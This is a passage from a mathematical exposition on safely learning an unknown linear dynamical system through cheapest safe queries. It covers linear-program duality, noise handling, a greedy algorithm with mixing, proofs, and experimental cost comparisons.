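Many data-driven methods give up this exactness. For example, suppose the learner knows that two entries in the first row of a $2 \times 2$ matrix lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1. From $(0.8, 0.8)$, the first coordinate of the next state is at most 0.8, so $(0.8, 0.8)$ is safe if the limit is 1. A method that encloses the possible pairs of entries in a box would also allow both to be 1, so it would predict a value of up to 1.6 and reject this safe state. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) uses more flexible shapes than boxes to enclose the matrices that fit noisy data,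 but the set of future states it computes can still be larger than the true one. The method's safety verdicts are sound, but it may fail to certify a safe system.

*Robust Data-Driven Invariant Sets for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead lists the corners of its uncertainty set and imposes a condition at each one. For its nonlinear systems, this condition is sufficient but not necessary for safety. For linear systems with a bounded $U_k$, checking every corner would give the exact safe set, if there are few enough corners to check.

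*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) also aims for exactness, but it works forwards in time. It starts from a set of states, computes where the systems that fit the data can take them, and tightens the result as new data arrive. This can show whether a proposed set of starting states is safe. The linear program works in the opposite direction and describes all safe starting states at once, so it can find the cheapest one.

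The multipliers also show which assumptions the proof of a query's safety uses. If a prior inequality has multiplier zero for every facet, the proof does not use it, so the query is safe even if that inequality is false.

### How large the program is

The table lists $n + r(s + kn)$ variables in total. With four state variables, a box-shaped safety region ($r = 8$), upper and lower bounds on all 16 entries of $A$ ($s = 32$) and three past observations, the total is $4 + 8(32 + 12) = 356$. The matrix equations expand to $rn^2 = 128$ scalar equations.

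For boxes in general, $r = 2n$ and $s = 2n^2$. Before the last of $n$ queries, the program has $6n^3 - 2n^2 + n$ variables. This is 5,810 for $n = 10$ and about six million for $n = 100$, which is large even for a linear program. But each equation contains at most $k + 3$ of the variables, so nearly all coefficients are zero, which solvers can exploit.

### A check by hand

Take again the $4 \times 4$ example from Ahmadi and colleagues, with every entry of $A$ between −4 and 4. Its safety region is the box of states with all four coordinates between −1 and 1. Write a starting state as $x = (d_1, d_2, d_3, d_4)$. The first coordinate of the next state is

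$$A_{11}d_1 + A_{12}d_2 + A_{13}d_3 + A_{14}d_4.$$

It is largest when each entry of $A$ is 4 or −4, with the same sign as the coordinate it multiplies. The maximum is $4(|d_1| + |d_2| + |d_3| + |d_4|)$, and the other rows give the same value. The first safe set is therefore

$$|d_1| + |d_2| + |d_3| + |d_4| \le \tfrac14.$$

The linear program should give the same answer. For the facet that limits the first coordinate to 1, the inequality $A_{1q} \le 4$ has a multiplier $\mu_q^+$ and $-A_{1q} \le 4$ has a multiplier $\mu_q^-$. The matrix equation requires $\mu_q^+ - \mu_q^- = d_q$, and the bound is four times the sum of all the multipliers. The bound is lowest when one multiplier in each pair is zero and the other is $|d_q|$. Multipliers for the other rows of $A$ only raise the bound, so they are zero. The condition is again $4\sum_q |d_q| \le 1$.

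Let the cost be $2 - d_1 - d_2$. The cheapest safe queries cost 1.75 and are the points on the edge from $(0.25, 0, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.25, 0, 0)$. A learner that picks $(0.25, 0, 0, 0)$ relies only on the eight bounds for the first column of $A$, so the query would be safe even if the other 24 bounds were wrong.

Now let the first column of the true matrix be $(2, 2, -2, 2)$, as it is in the example. The system moves to $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$, and the learner can read off the whole column. In the linear program, the observation offers a new way to account for $d_1$: setting the first entry of $\eta_1$ to $4d_1$ contributes $4d_1 \times 0.5 = 2d_1$ to the bound, where the prior inequalities contributed $4|d_1|$. The other facets work the same way, and the safe set grows to

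$$2|d_1| + 4(|d_2| + |d_3| + |d_4|) \le 1.$$

The cheapest query is now $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$, at a cost of 1.5, but it has the same direction as the first query, so the learner gains no new information from it.

The observation changed only the coefficient of $d_1$, because separate bounds on the entries do not restrict how the columns relate to each other. Other kinds of prior knowledge link the columns, such as a limit $L$ on the factor by which $A$ can stretch any vector. Vanelli and Hendrickx (2025) assume such a limit in *Physics-informed data-driven control without persistence of excitation*. They prove that, with noise-free data, the possible next states from a given state exactly fill an ellipsoid, which is flattened in limiting cases.

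For a system with two coordinates, a unit square as the safety region and $L = 1.25$, the first safe set is the disc of radius 0.8. Suppose the learner starts the system at $(0.8, 0)$ and it moves to $(0, 0.8)$. From a new state $(d_1, d_2)$, the system can then reach an ellipse centred at $(0, d_1)$, with half-widths $1.25|d_2|$ horizontally and $0.75|d_2|$ vertically. So the observation of the first column has also narrowed the second. The safe set becomes

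$$|d_2| \le 0.8, \quad |d_1| + 0.75|d_2| \le 1.$$

In general, the centre of the ellipsoid depends linearly on the starting state, and the ellipsoid's size is proportional to the length of a vector that also depends linearly on the starting state. Outside the limiting cases, we can therefore find the cheapest safe query under a stretch limit by solving a second-order cone program.

### Disturbances and measurement errors

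Real systems also respond to outside forces. Adding a disturbance $w_t$ gives the law of motion $x_{t+1} = A_\star x_t + w_t$. The learner knows only that each entry of $w_t$ is at most $W_t$ in size. The disturbance may be adversarial, so it can take the worst allowed value every time. In 2020 Ahmadi and colleagues only remarked that a linear program could guarantee safety in this case, but the full version includes the program itself.

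The disturbance enters in two places. It can push the next state towards facet $i$ by up to $W_{k+1}\lVert h_i\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. It also blurs the past observations, so each equation $Ax_\ell = y_\ell$ gives way to two inequalities per coordinate, which together allow $Ax_\ell$ to differ from $y_\ell$ by up to $W_\ell$. Inequalities need nonnegative multipliers, so a pair $\eta_\ell^+, \eta_\ell^- \ge 0$ replaces $\eta_\ell$. Their difference takes the place of $\eta_\ell$ in the matrix equation, and the bound for facet $i$ becomes

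$$\sum_{j} \mu_j^{(i)} v_j + \sum_{\ell} y_\ell^{\mathsf T}\bigl(\eta_\ell^{+(i)} - \eta_\ell^{-(i)}\bigr) + \sum_{\ell} W_\ell \bigl(\lVert \eta_\ell^{+(i)}\rVert_1 + \lVert \eta_\ell^{-(i)}\rVert_1\bigr) + W_{k+1}\lVert h_i\rVert_1 \le b_i.$$

For nonnegative vectors, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries, so the constraint is still linear. The more a safety proof relies on an observation, the larger the margin it must add for that observation's error.

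Measurement noise is simpler to handle. If the sensor reads $y_\ell = A_\star x_\ell + z_\ell$ and each entry of $z_\ell$ is at most $Z_\ell$ in size, the same formula applies with $Z_\ell$ in place of $W_\ell$. The last term on the left drops out because sensor error does not move the system. With disturbances, noise or both, the program has $n + r(s + 2kn)$ variables, 452 instead of 356, and still describes the safe set exactly.

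The table gives the largest safe value of $d_1$ in the box example, with the other coordinates at zero and error bounds of 0.1. The first query uses the largest safe value. The errors in the first run are zero, though the learner cannot know this.

| Errors the learner allows for | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Measurement noise | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| Disturbances | 0.225 | 0.368 |
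| Both | 0.225 | 0.312 |

With measurement noise, for instance, the first run shows only that $A_{11}$ lies between 1.6 and 2.4. A second query in the same direction then becomes useful, because starting further out reduces the effect of the same sensor error. Starting from 0.417, the learner can determine $A_{11}$ to within 0.24.

The program stays linear if the set of allowed errors is a polytope (a bounded polyhedron), such as a box. Limiting the Euclidean length of the error would add second-order cone constraints.

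*Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) also treats disturbances and measurement noise separately, and looks for regions that the system never leaves despite them. Noisy data can leave an unbounded set of possible systems, so the paper requires the recorded states and control inputs to span all directions. A learner that has made no queries cannot meet this requirement, so its first safe query depends on prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is still useful after data have been collected. In a numerical example in *Unifying Direct and Indirect Learning for Safe Control of Linear Systems* (2025), adding it to the data shrinks the set of possible systems, and so does a longer record. With more data, the method can find a safe controller at higher noise levels.

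### Costs that are not linear

The derivation of the safe set doesn't use the cost, so the learner can change either without changing the other. For a nonlinear cost function $c(x)$, Ahmadi and colleagues add a variable $\beta$ and minimise it subject to $c(x) \le \beta$. At the optimum, $\beta$ equals the lowest cost of any safe query. The problem remains tractable if the cost is semidefinite-representable, that is, a convex function for which semidefinite constraints, possibly with extra variables, can express $c(x) \le \beta$.

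The type of program depends on the cost:

- If the cost is the highest of several linear tariffs, $\beta$ must be at least as large as each of them, and the program stays linear.
- If the cost is the distance from a place where the machine is stored, $c(x) \le \beta$ is a second-order cone constraint.

Suppose the machine in the box example is stored at $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and the cost is the distance from there. The cheapest first query is then $(0.125, 0.125, 0, 0)$, at a cost of about 1.24. This is the midpoint of the edge whose queries all tied for cheapest under the linear cost.

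*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) combines the same duality step with a quadratic objective. The learner chooses a control input while unsure of the system's current state. The uncertain coefficients of the safety condition lie in a polytope, and the condition holds exactly when suitable multipliers exist. The objective is the squared distance from the designer's preferred control, so the result is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve while the system runs.

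If the cost is not convex, the safe set is still a polyhedron, but finding its cheapest point can be NP-hard. To see this, take the unit box in $n$ dimensions as the safety region and let every entry of $A$ lie between $-1/n$ and $1/n$. No such matrix can move a state out of the box in one step, so the whole box is safe. Now take a network with $n$ nodes and $m$ links, and let the query cost be

$$c(x) = m - \tfrac14 \sum_{\text{links } (p,q)} (d_p - d_q)^2.$$

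This cost is never negative on the box. It is also concave, so some corner of the box is cheapest. Every coordinate of a corner is 1 or −1, so the corner divides the nodes into two groups, and the cost counts the links within each group. Finding the cheapest safe query would therefore solve max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes so that the most links run between the groups. The difficulty comes entirely from the cost, since the safe set is just a box.

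A learner with a nonconvex cost can still use a local search that stays within the constraints. The query it returns is safe but may not be the cheapest. In the example with one unknown number, the first safe set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If the cost is $1.2 - x^2 - 0.2x$, a search that starts at −0.3 moves left and stops at −0.5, where the cost is 1.05. The cost at 0.5 is only 0.85.

Some nonconvex costs are easy to break into convex parts. If a machine can come from either of two depots and the cost is the distance from the nearer one, the learner can solve one convex program for each depot and keep the solution with the lower cost. This works only when the number of alternatives is small. If each of 20 coordinates had its own choice between two tariffs, the learner would have to solve about a million programs.

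## When the cheapest query teaches nothing

A learner that makes the cheapest safe query in every round may never learn the system. In the $4 \times 4$ box example, the cheapest second query has the same direction as the first and teaches the learner nothing. The safe set does not change, so the cheapest third query is the same as the second. A learner that always follows the greedy rule repeats this query forever and never finds the other three columns of the matrix.

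### A learner that gets stuck

A smaller example shows how little it takes to get out. Let the state have two coordinates, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, and let every entry of $A$ lie between −2 and 2. A query at $(x_1, x_2)$ costs $1 - x_1$. The true matrix, which the learner does not know, is

$$A_\star = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At the start, either coordinate of the next state can reach $2|x_1| + 2|x_2|$, so the safe set is $|x_1| + |x_2| \le 1/2$. The cheapest safe query is $(0.5, 0)$, at a cost of 0.5. The system moves to $(0.25, 0.5)$, and doubling this gives the first column of the matrix, $(0.5, 1)$.

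The second column is still unknown. From $(x_1, x_2)$, the first coordinate of the next state can now reach $0.5|x_1| + 2|x_2|$ and the second can reach $|x_1| + 2|x_2|$. The second limit is the stricter one, so the safe set is

$$|x_1| + 2|x_2| \le 1.$$

The cheapest query is $(1, 0)$, which costs nothing. But the learner already knows that the system will move to $(0.5, 1)$, so it learns nothing from the run and chooses the same query in every later round. If each query also carries a fixed fee, the learner pays that fee every round.

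The first query caused this problem by removing the uncertainty along the $x_1$ axis. This doubled the safe set's length in that direction, but the set still ends at 0.5 along the $x_2$ axis. Experiments tend to make further experiments in the same direction cheaper, so a rule based only on cost keeps choosing that direction.

The learner can avoid this by moving the second query slightly, to $(1 - \varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$. This state is safe, since $1 - \varepsilon + 2 \cdot \varepsilon/2 = 1$, and it costs $\varepsilon$. The system moves to $(0.5,\; 1 - 1.25\varepsilon)$. The learner subtracts the first column's contribution, $(1-\varepsilon)(0.5, 1)$, which leaves $(0.5\varepsilon, -0.25\varepsilon)$. Dividing by $\varepsilon/2$ gives the second column, $(1, -0.5)$, which completes the learning.

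The total cost is $0.5 + \varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ always lowers it. No plan costs exactly 0.5, because it would have to start at $(0.5, 0)$ and make all its other queries at $x_1 = 1$, where $(1, 0)$ is the only safe state. So this example has no cheapest complete plan, only plans whose costs come as close to 0.5 as one likes.

Researchers in control and reinforcement learning call a similar trap incomplete learning. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two control inputs whose effects are unknown. A controller that starts by estimating the second input's effect as zero does not use that input, so its data contain no information about the effect and the estimate stays at zero. Szpruch and colleagues separate the episodes in which the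 controller explores from those in which it acts greedily. Their system has random noise, so the controller has to keep exploring, whereas without noise a slight change to a query is enough. Over $N$ episodes, the controller's regret, meaning its total shortfall compared with a controller that knows the system, grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}$.

### Algorithm 1

Ahmadi and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in 2020, and the full version of their work keeps it unchanged. The user chooses a mixing share $\varepsilon$, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. After $k$ queries, for $k = 0, 1, \ldots, n-1$, the learner goes through these steps:

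1. Check whether $U_k$ contains only one matrix. For each entry of $A$, one linear program finds its largest value over $U_k$ and another finds its smallest. If the two values agree for every entry, return the matrix and stop.
2. Solve the linear program for the cheapest safe query, $x_k^\star$.
3. If $x_k^\star$ is linearly independent of the earlier queries $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, meaning that no combination of them produces it, start the system there.
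4. Otherwise, look for a safe state $z$ that is linearly independent of the earlier queries. If there is one, start the system at $x_{k+1} = (1 - \varepsilon)x_k^\star + \varepsilon z$.
5. If there is no such $z$, declare that safe learning is impossible and stop.

If the learner completes all $n$ rounds, it has $n$ linearly independent queries. It uses them as the columns of a matrix $X$, uses the observed next states as the columns of a matrix $Y$ in the same order, and returns $A_\star = YX^{-1}$.

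The mixed query in step 4 is safe because the safe set is convex and contains both $x_k^\star$ and $z$. It also adds a new direction, because $x_k^\star$ is a combination of the earlier queries and $z$ is not. With a linear cost, mixing adds $\varepsilon$ times the difference in cost between $z$ and $x_k^\star$. In the two-coordinate example, $x_1^\star = (1, 0)$ and the learner can take $z = (0, 0.5)$, which costs 1. Mixing them gives the query $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$ from above, which costs $\varepsilon$ more than $x_1^\star$.

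Finding $z$ takes some care because the linear program describes the safe set only indirectly, through the multipliers. Ahmadi and colleagues look for a nonzero vector $w$ that is perpendicular to every direction found so far and has the form

$$w = \lambda^+ p - \lambda^- q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are safe states and $\lambda^+, \lambda^- \ge 0$. Every combination of safe states has this form, because one can collect the terms with positive coefficients in the first part and those with negative coefficients in the second. If such a $w$ exists, $p$ or $q$ must have a new direction. Otherwise $w$ would be a combination of the old directions and also perpendicular to all of them, and only the zero vector is both. Treating $\lambda^+ p$ and $\lambda^- q$ as the variables makes the conditions linear, so $2n$ linear programs, two for each coordinate of $w$, settle whether $w$ can be anything but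 zero.

The published algorithm repeats this search until it has a full set of independent safe directions, which takes at most $2n^2$ linear programs. The learner's earlier queries are independent and still safe, so it can instead start from them and search for just one more direction, which takes $2n$ programs.

Even without the shortcut, the total number of programs is modest. Each round needs $2n^2$ programs for step 1, one for step 2 and at most $2n^2$ for step 4, so all $n$ rounds need at most $n(4n^2 + 1)$, which is 260 for $n = 4$ and 4,010 for $n = 10$.

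Van Waarde (2021), in *Beyond Persistent Excitation*, gives a rule with the same logic for systems with control inputs. The experimenter cannot restart the system but chooses an input at every step. If the current state is not a linear combination of earlier states, any input adds a new direction to the data. If it is, the past data determine a linear expression in the state and input that was zero at every earlier step, and the experimenter picks an input that makes it nonzero. With $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, this identifies the system from $n + m$ samples, the fewest possible, provided that the inputs can steer the system to any state. *Online experiment design for continuous-time systems using generalized filtering* (2025) extends the rule to continuous time, with inputs that stay constant between switching times. Because the rule has no safety region, an input that adds a new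 direction is always available, whereas Algorithm 1 must handle the case where there is none.

### Why no safe method can do better

If Algorithm 1 returns a matrix, it is the true one, because either it is the only matrix left in $U_k$ or the learner has observed $n$ independent queries, in which case $AX = Y$ has only one solution. Each query was in the safe set at the time it was made.

It is harder to show that the algorithm never gives up too early. Suppose it stops after $m < n$ queries and declares safe learning impossible. More than one matrix is then left in $U_m$, and every state in $S_m^1$ is a linear combination of $x_1, \ldots, x_m$. Now let a rival learner with the same prior knowledge make any safe queries it likes. Ahmadi and colleagues prove by induction that all of the rival's queries lie in $S_m^1$:

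- The rival's first query has to be in $S_0^1$, which is part of $S_m^1$.
- Suppose its first $k$ queries are in $S_m^1$. Each is a combination of $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, so a matrix that gives the right next states from $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ also gives the right next states from the rival's queries. The rival has therefore not ruled out a single matrix in $U_m$.
- The rival must still guard against every matrix in $U_m$, so any state that it can prove safe is in $S_m^1$. This includes its next query.

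$U_m$ contains at least two matrices, and the rival cannot rule out any of them, however many queries it makes. So safe learning is possible if and only if Algorithm 1 returns a matrix. This holds for every cost vector and every $\varepsilon$, because the argument does not use the cost or the mixing share.

It also follows that if safe learning is possible at all, $n$ queries are enough, though the safety constraint may still raise the cost of learning. If the true matrix $A_\star$ lies in the interior of $U_0$, fewer than $n$ queries are not enough. Some nonzero vector $w$ would be perpendicular to all of them, and adding a small multiple of $w^{\mathsf T}$ to any row of $A_\star$ would change none of the observations.

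The impossibility verdict depends on the true system, which is unknown at first, so the learner may have to make several queries before reaching that verdict. The verdict also applies to longer horizons.

### When a plan made in advance cannot work

An offline plan fixes all its queries before the first observation, so it can use only states in $S_0^1$. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which no offline plan can learn the system but Algorithm 1 learns it in two queries. Both coordinates of the state must stay between 1 and 3. The learner knows that the diagonal entries of $A$ lie between 1 and 2 and the other two between 0 and 1. The first coordinate of the next state can be as large as $2x_1 + x_2$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are at least 1, this is at most 3 only at $(1, 1)$, so $(1, 1)$ is the only safe state.

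The true matrix has rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the system moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$. The entries of the first row add up to 1, and given the bounds they can only be 1 and 0. The entries of the second row add up to 2, so that row could be any $(s, 2-s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. An offline plan cannot narrow this down, because it can only repeat the query at $(1, 1)$.

A sequential learner now knows that the first coordinate will stay where it is and that the second coordinate of the next state is at most the larger of $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. The safe set has therefore grown from a single point to a quadrilateral with corners $(1, 1)$, $(2, 1)$, $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1, 1.5)$. From $(2, 1)$, for example, the system moves to $(2, 3)$, which shows that $s = 1$. If $(1, 1)$ is again the cheapest query, Algorithm 1 mixes in a share of a state such as $(2, 1)$ and still finishes in two queries.

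With the same region and the same prior knowledge, other true matrices give different results:

| Rows of the true matrix | Next state from $(1, 1)$ | Safe set after one query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | Not needed | Learned in one query |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 2)$ | The quadrilateral | Learned in two queries |
| $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 2)$ | Only $(1, 1)$ | Exact learning is impossible |

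In the first row of the table, both coordinates of the next state are as small as the bounds allow, so every entry of the matrix must be at its lower bound, and only one matrix is possible. The check in step 1 detects this and saves the learner a query.

In the last row, the learner finds that the first row of the matrix is $(2, 1)$. This means $(1, 1)$ will always be the only safe state, so the learner can never find $s$. It can still predict safe runs without $s$, because the only safe run starts at $(1, 1)$ and the learner has already seen where that state leads. This meets the general learning condition, but not the stricter requirement that a single matrix remain.

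Offline plans fail only in special cases. If the safety region contains the origin in its interior and $U_0$ is bounded, every state close enough to the origin is safe under every possible matrix. These states point in all directions, so we can choose $n$ linearly independent ones in advance and identify the system from them. Safe learning is then always possible, and the only benefit of using observations along the way is a lower cost. This argument doesn't apply to the example because its safety region starts at 1 and so excludes the origin.

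Without a safety region, planning the inputs ahead requires more data but does not prevent learning. Van Waarde compares his rule with the standard offline design, which fixes a sufficiently varied sequence of inputs in advance. That design works for every system that the inputs can steer to any state, but it needs at least $nm + n + m$ samples. With four state variables ($n = 4$) and two inputs ($m = 2$), it needs at least 14 samples, while his rule needs 6.

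### What the proof needs

The proof relies on the fact that linear systems which agree on $x_1, \ldots, x_m$ also agree on every linear combination of these states. Querying such a combination therefore gives no new information, so a rival that queries only these combinations can't learn anything more about the system.

If the true system has even a small nonlinear term, its behaviour at $(0.5, 0)$ no longer determines its behaviour at $(1, 0)$. Knowing $n$ next states is therefore not enough to identify the system, and Ahmadi and colleagues do not expect to learn a nonlinear system in $n$ queries. In a nonlinear test case, they avoid stalling by minimising a new random linear function in each round instead of the query cost. This spreads the queries over the safe set, but they are no longer chosen to be the cheapest.

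Measurement errors also invalidate the proof. If every reading may be slightly off, many matrices normally fit the data, so the check in step 1 fails however many queries the learner makes. A verdict of impossibility is no longer valid either, because a second query in an old direction can now add information. The linear program can still keep each run safe if the learner has a bound on the errors, but exact learning in $n$ queries is no longer guaranteed. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) described experiment design for noisy data as largely unexplored. Ahmadi and colleagues leave a statistical analysis of safe learning with random noise to future work.

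### How small the mixing share can be

With exact data, any positive share $\varepsilon$ leads to the true matrix, so the learner would like a tiny $\varepsilon$. But a tiny share makes the new query almost parallel to the old ones, which makes the matrix $X$ nearly singular. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore advise choosing the smallest $\varepsilon$ that doesn't make $X$ ill-conditioned, and use 0.01 in the $4 \times 4$ example.

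The two-coordinate example shows what happens if the readings contain errors. Suppose each coordinate of a reading may be off by up to $\delta$. The learner doubles the first reading to get the first column, so the error there is at most $2\delta$. For the second column, it subtracts $1-\varepsilon$ times the first column from the second reading and divides by $\varepsilon/2$. The error can be as large as

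$$\frac{\delta + (1-\varepsilon) \cdot 2\delta}{\varepsilon/2} = \frac{6 - 4\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\delta.$$

The table shows this for $\delta = 0.001$, along with the smallest singular value of $X$, which is the shortest length $X$ can shrink a vector of length 1 to. A value of zero would mean the queries are parallel.

| Share $\varepsilon$ | Second query | Its cost | Smallest singular value | Largest error in second column |
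|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0, 0.5)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | $(0.5, 0.25)$ | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | $(0.9, 0.05)$ | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | $(0.99, 0.005)$ | 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.596 |
| 0.001 | $(0.999, 0.0005)$ | 0.001 | 0.00022 | 5.996 |

For small shares, making the query ten times cheaper makes the error about ten times larger. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the possible error is larger than the whole range from −2 to 2 that the learner started with, so the query is nearly free and nearly useless. (With errors of this size, the first column is also slightly uncertain, and a careful learner would scale the later queries down by about 0.2% to stay safe. The table leaves this out.)

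A learner that can tolerate an error of $\tau$ in each entry needs a share of at least

$$\varepsilon = \frac{6\delta}{\tau + 4\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.001$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this is about 0.11. A sensor ten times as accurate lowers it to about 0.012, so a better sensor makes learning cheaper.

When measurements contain errors, the query at $(1, 0)$ also has some value, because it costs nothing and measures the first column to within $\delta$ instead of $2\delta$. If the learner makes this query before the mixed one, the largest error in the second column falls to $(4 - 2\varepsilon)\delta/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it falls from 0.056 to 0.038.

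A sensible share does not fully protect the learner, because Algorithm 1 mixes only when the cheapest query is exactly dependent on earlier ones. If the cheapest query differs from an old direction by a thousandth, the learner treats it as independent and uses it unchanged. The errors then grow about as much as they would with a tiny share. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) makes a similar point about experiments with control inputs. With noisy data, these experiments need both a full set of independent directions and a smallest singular value above a threshold that depends on the noise.

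The learner can build a similar requirement into the search for the next query. It chooses unit vectors $w_1, \ldots, w_{n-k}$ that are perpendicular to each other and to all $k$ earlier queries, and requires that $w_j^{\mathsf T} x$ be at least $t$ or at most $-t$ for at least one $j$. Each of these $2(n-k)$ alternatives adds one linear inequality to the program for the cheapest safe query. The learner solves all the resulting programs and keeps the cheapest solution. In the two-coordinate example, this gives $(1 - 2t, t)$ or its mirror image $(1 - 2t, -t)$. The first is the mixed query with $\varepsilon = 2t$, so in this example mixing was already the cheapest way to move a given distance in a new direction.

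## How far the greedy rule falls short of the cheapest plan

Mixing in new directions ensures that Algorithm 1 learns the system whenever safe learning is possible. But it still chooses the cheapest or nearly the cheapest query available at each step. Choosing slightly more expensive queries early on may make much cheaper ones available later. To measure how much the greedy rule loses, we need to know the cost of the cheapest complete plan.

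### The problem for a planner who knows the system

Unlike the learner, a planner who already knew the true matrix $A_\star$ could predict how the system will respond to each query. Ahmadi and colleagues write down the problem that such a planner would face:

$$\inf_{m,\; x_1, \ldots, x_m} \; \sum_{k=1}^{m} c(x_k)$$

subject to

$$x_k \in S \text{ and } A x_k \in S \text{ for every } A \in U_0 \text{ with } A x_j = A_\star x_j \text{ for all } j < k \quad (k = 1, \ldots, m),$$
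$$A_\star \text{ is the only } A \in U_0 \text{ with } A x_k = A_\star x_k \text{ for all } k \le m.$$

Although the planner knows $A_\star$, each of its queries must be safe under every system that fits the earlier responses, just like the learner's. It can use its knowledge only to choose which safe queries to make and in what order. The problem uses an infimum because a cheapest plan may not exist, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. When the true system is $A_\star$, no learner can have a total cost below this infimum.

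In the greedy problem, duality led to a linear program because the earlier queries were data. For the planner they are unknowns. If the second query is to respect facet $i$ of the safety region, there must be multipliers $\mu \ge 0$ and $\eta$ with

$$h_i x_2^{\mathsf T} = \sum_{j} \mu_j V_j + \eta\, x_1^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \sum_j \mu_j v_j + \eta^{\mathsf T} A_\star x_1 \le b_i.$$

Both conditions multiply the unknown $\eta$ by the unknown $x_1$. Such constraints are called bilinear, because they become linear once either factor is fixed. They can describe non-convex sets. For example, $\eta x = 1$ holds at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ but not at their midpoint, $(0, 0)$. The third query adds products with both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and so on. With four state variables, four queries and a box as the safety region, the matrix equations contain 768 different products of unknowns.

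### Why bilinear does not have to mean hard

Ahmadi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this problem is tractable, even for a fixed number of queries. They do not prove that it is hard.

Bilinear problems are hard as a class. One of the simplest is to maximise a bilinear function of two vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) includes a proof that this is NP-hard, even if we accept an answer with a certain fixed error. *On the Complexity of Linear Programs with Parametric Constraint Matrices* (2026) shows that even one unknown multiplier in the constraint matrix of a linear program can make it NP-hard to find the setting that gives the lowest optimal value.

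But a hard class can contain easy problems. Ćustić and Sokol (2016), in *The Bilinear Assignment Problem*, study a problem that is NP-hard in general but solvable in polynomial time when its cost matrix has rank one and meets some further restrictions. Problems that are hard in theory can also be solved quickly in practice. *On the Complexity of Linear Programs with Parametric Constraint Matrices* reports that a solver found the lowest value in 179 of 180 test instances, with a median time under a second.

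To prove the planner's problem hard, one must show how to rewrite any instance of a known hard problem as a choice of safety region, prior knowledge, cost and true matrix. The planner's products have a special structure that may or may not allow this. With one state variable, for instance, the problem is easy, because any nonzero query reveals the whole system.

### Two yardsticks

Ahmadi and colleagues compare the greedy rule with two totals that are easy to compute. The first is the cost of the best offline plan, which must choose all its queries from the first safe set, $S_0^1$. Let $x_0^\star$ be the cheapest state in that set. If the set contains $n$ independent states, the plan can make $n$ queries very close to $x_0^\star$, mixing a small amount of a different direction into each, and its total cost approaches $n\,c(x_0^\star)$. Apart from the cost of mixing, the greedy learner's total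 never exceeds this, because the cost of the cheapest safe query never rises.

The other benchmark is the clairvoyant bound, a lower bound on the total cost of any plan. Let $x^\star$ be the cheapest state from which the true system stays safe for one step. Every query costs at least $c(x^\star)$. If $A_\star$ lies in the interior of $U_0$, learning takes at least $n$ queries, so any plan costs at least $n\,c(x^\star)$. Computing this bound takes one linear program.

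Comparing a learner with someone who knows the answer is a harsh test. Charikar and colleagues used the same test for problems where each bit of an unknown input has a price, as *Query strategies for priced information, revisited* (2020) explains. They compared a strategy's cost on each input with the cost of the cheapest set of bits that proves the answer for that input. Suppose the task is to find out whether any of ten bits is 1, each bit costs 1 to read, and only the last bit is 1. The cheapest proof costs 1, but reading the bits in order costs 10. That paper and *No Price Tags?* (2025) use a milder standard, the expected cost of the best strategy that does not know the input. Applying that standard to safe learning would require a probability distribution over the possible systems.

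### What the experiments found

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the greedy rule on the $4 \times 4$ box example, with a mixing share of 0.01, and then on 100 random instances with the same safety region and prior knowledge. For each instance, they drew the true matrix at random from the matrices with integer entries between −4 and 4, and the cost vector at random from the unit vectors. Algorithm 1 learned the system in four queries every time.

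| | Box example | Box example, with 2 added per query | Average of 100 instances | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best offline plan | −1 | 7 | −0.7717 | 0.1038 |
| Greedy rule | −1.6385 | 6.3615 | −1.2151 | 0.4310 |
| Clairvoyant bound | −2.2264 | 5.7736 | −3.1792 | 1.2243 |

The costs are negative because Ahmadi and colleagues leave out a constant. The cost in the box example is $-d_1 - d_2$, which can be as low as −2 in the safety region. Adding 2 to the cost of every query makes all costs nonnegative and raises each total by 8, since all three totals cover four queries. Only the differences between the rows are meaningful, because adding the constant leaves them unchanged but changes the percentages. The greedy total is 64% further below zero than the offline total without the constant, and 9% lower with it.

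In the box example, using observations along the way saves 0.64, about half the distance from the offline plan to the clairvoyant bound. In the random instances, the average saving is 0.44, only 18% of the average distance, so the box example makes the greedy rule look better than a typical instance does. The offline totals vary little because the first safe set is the same in every instance, so they depend only on the cost vector. Each total is minus the largest absolute value among that vector's entries.

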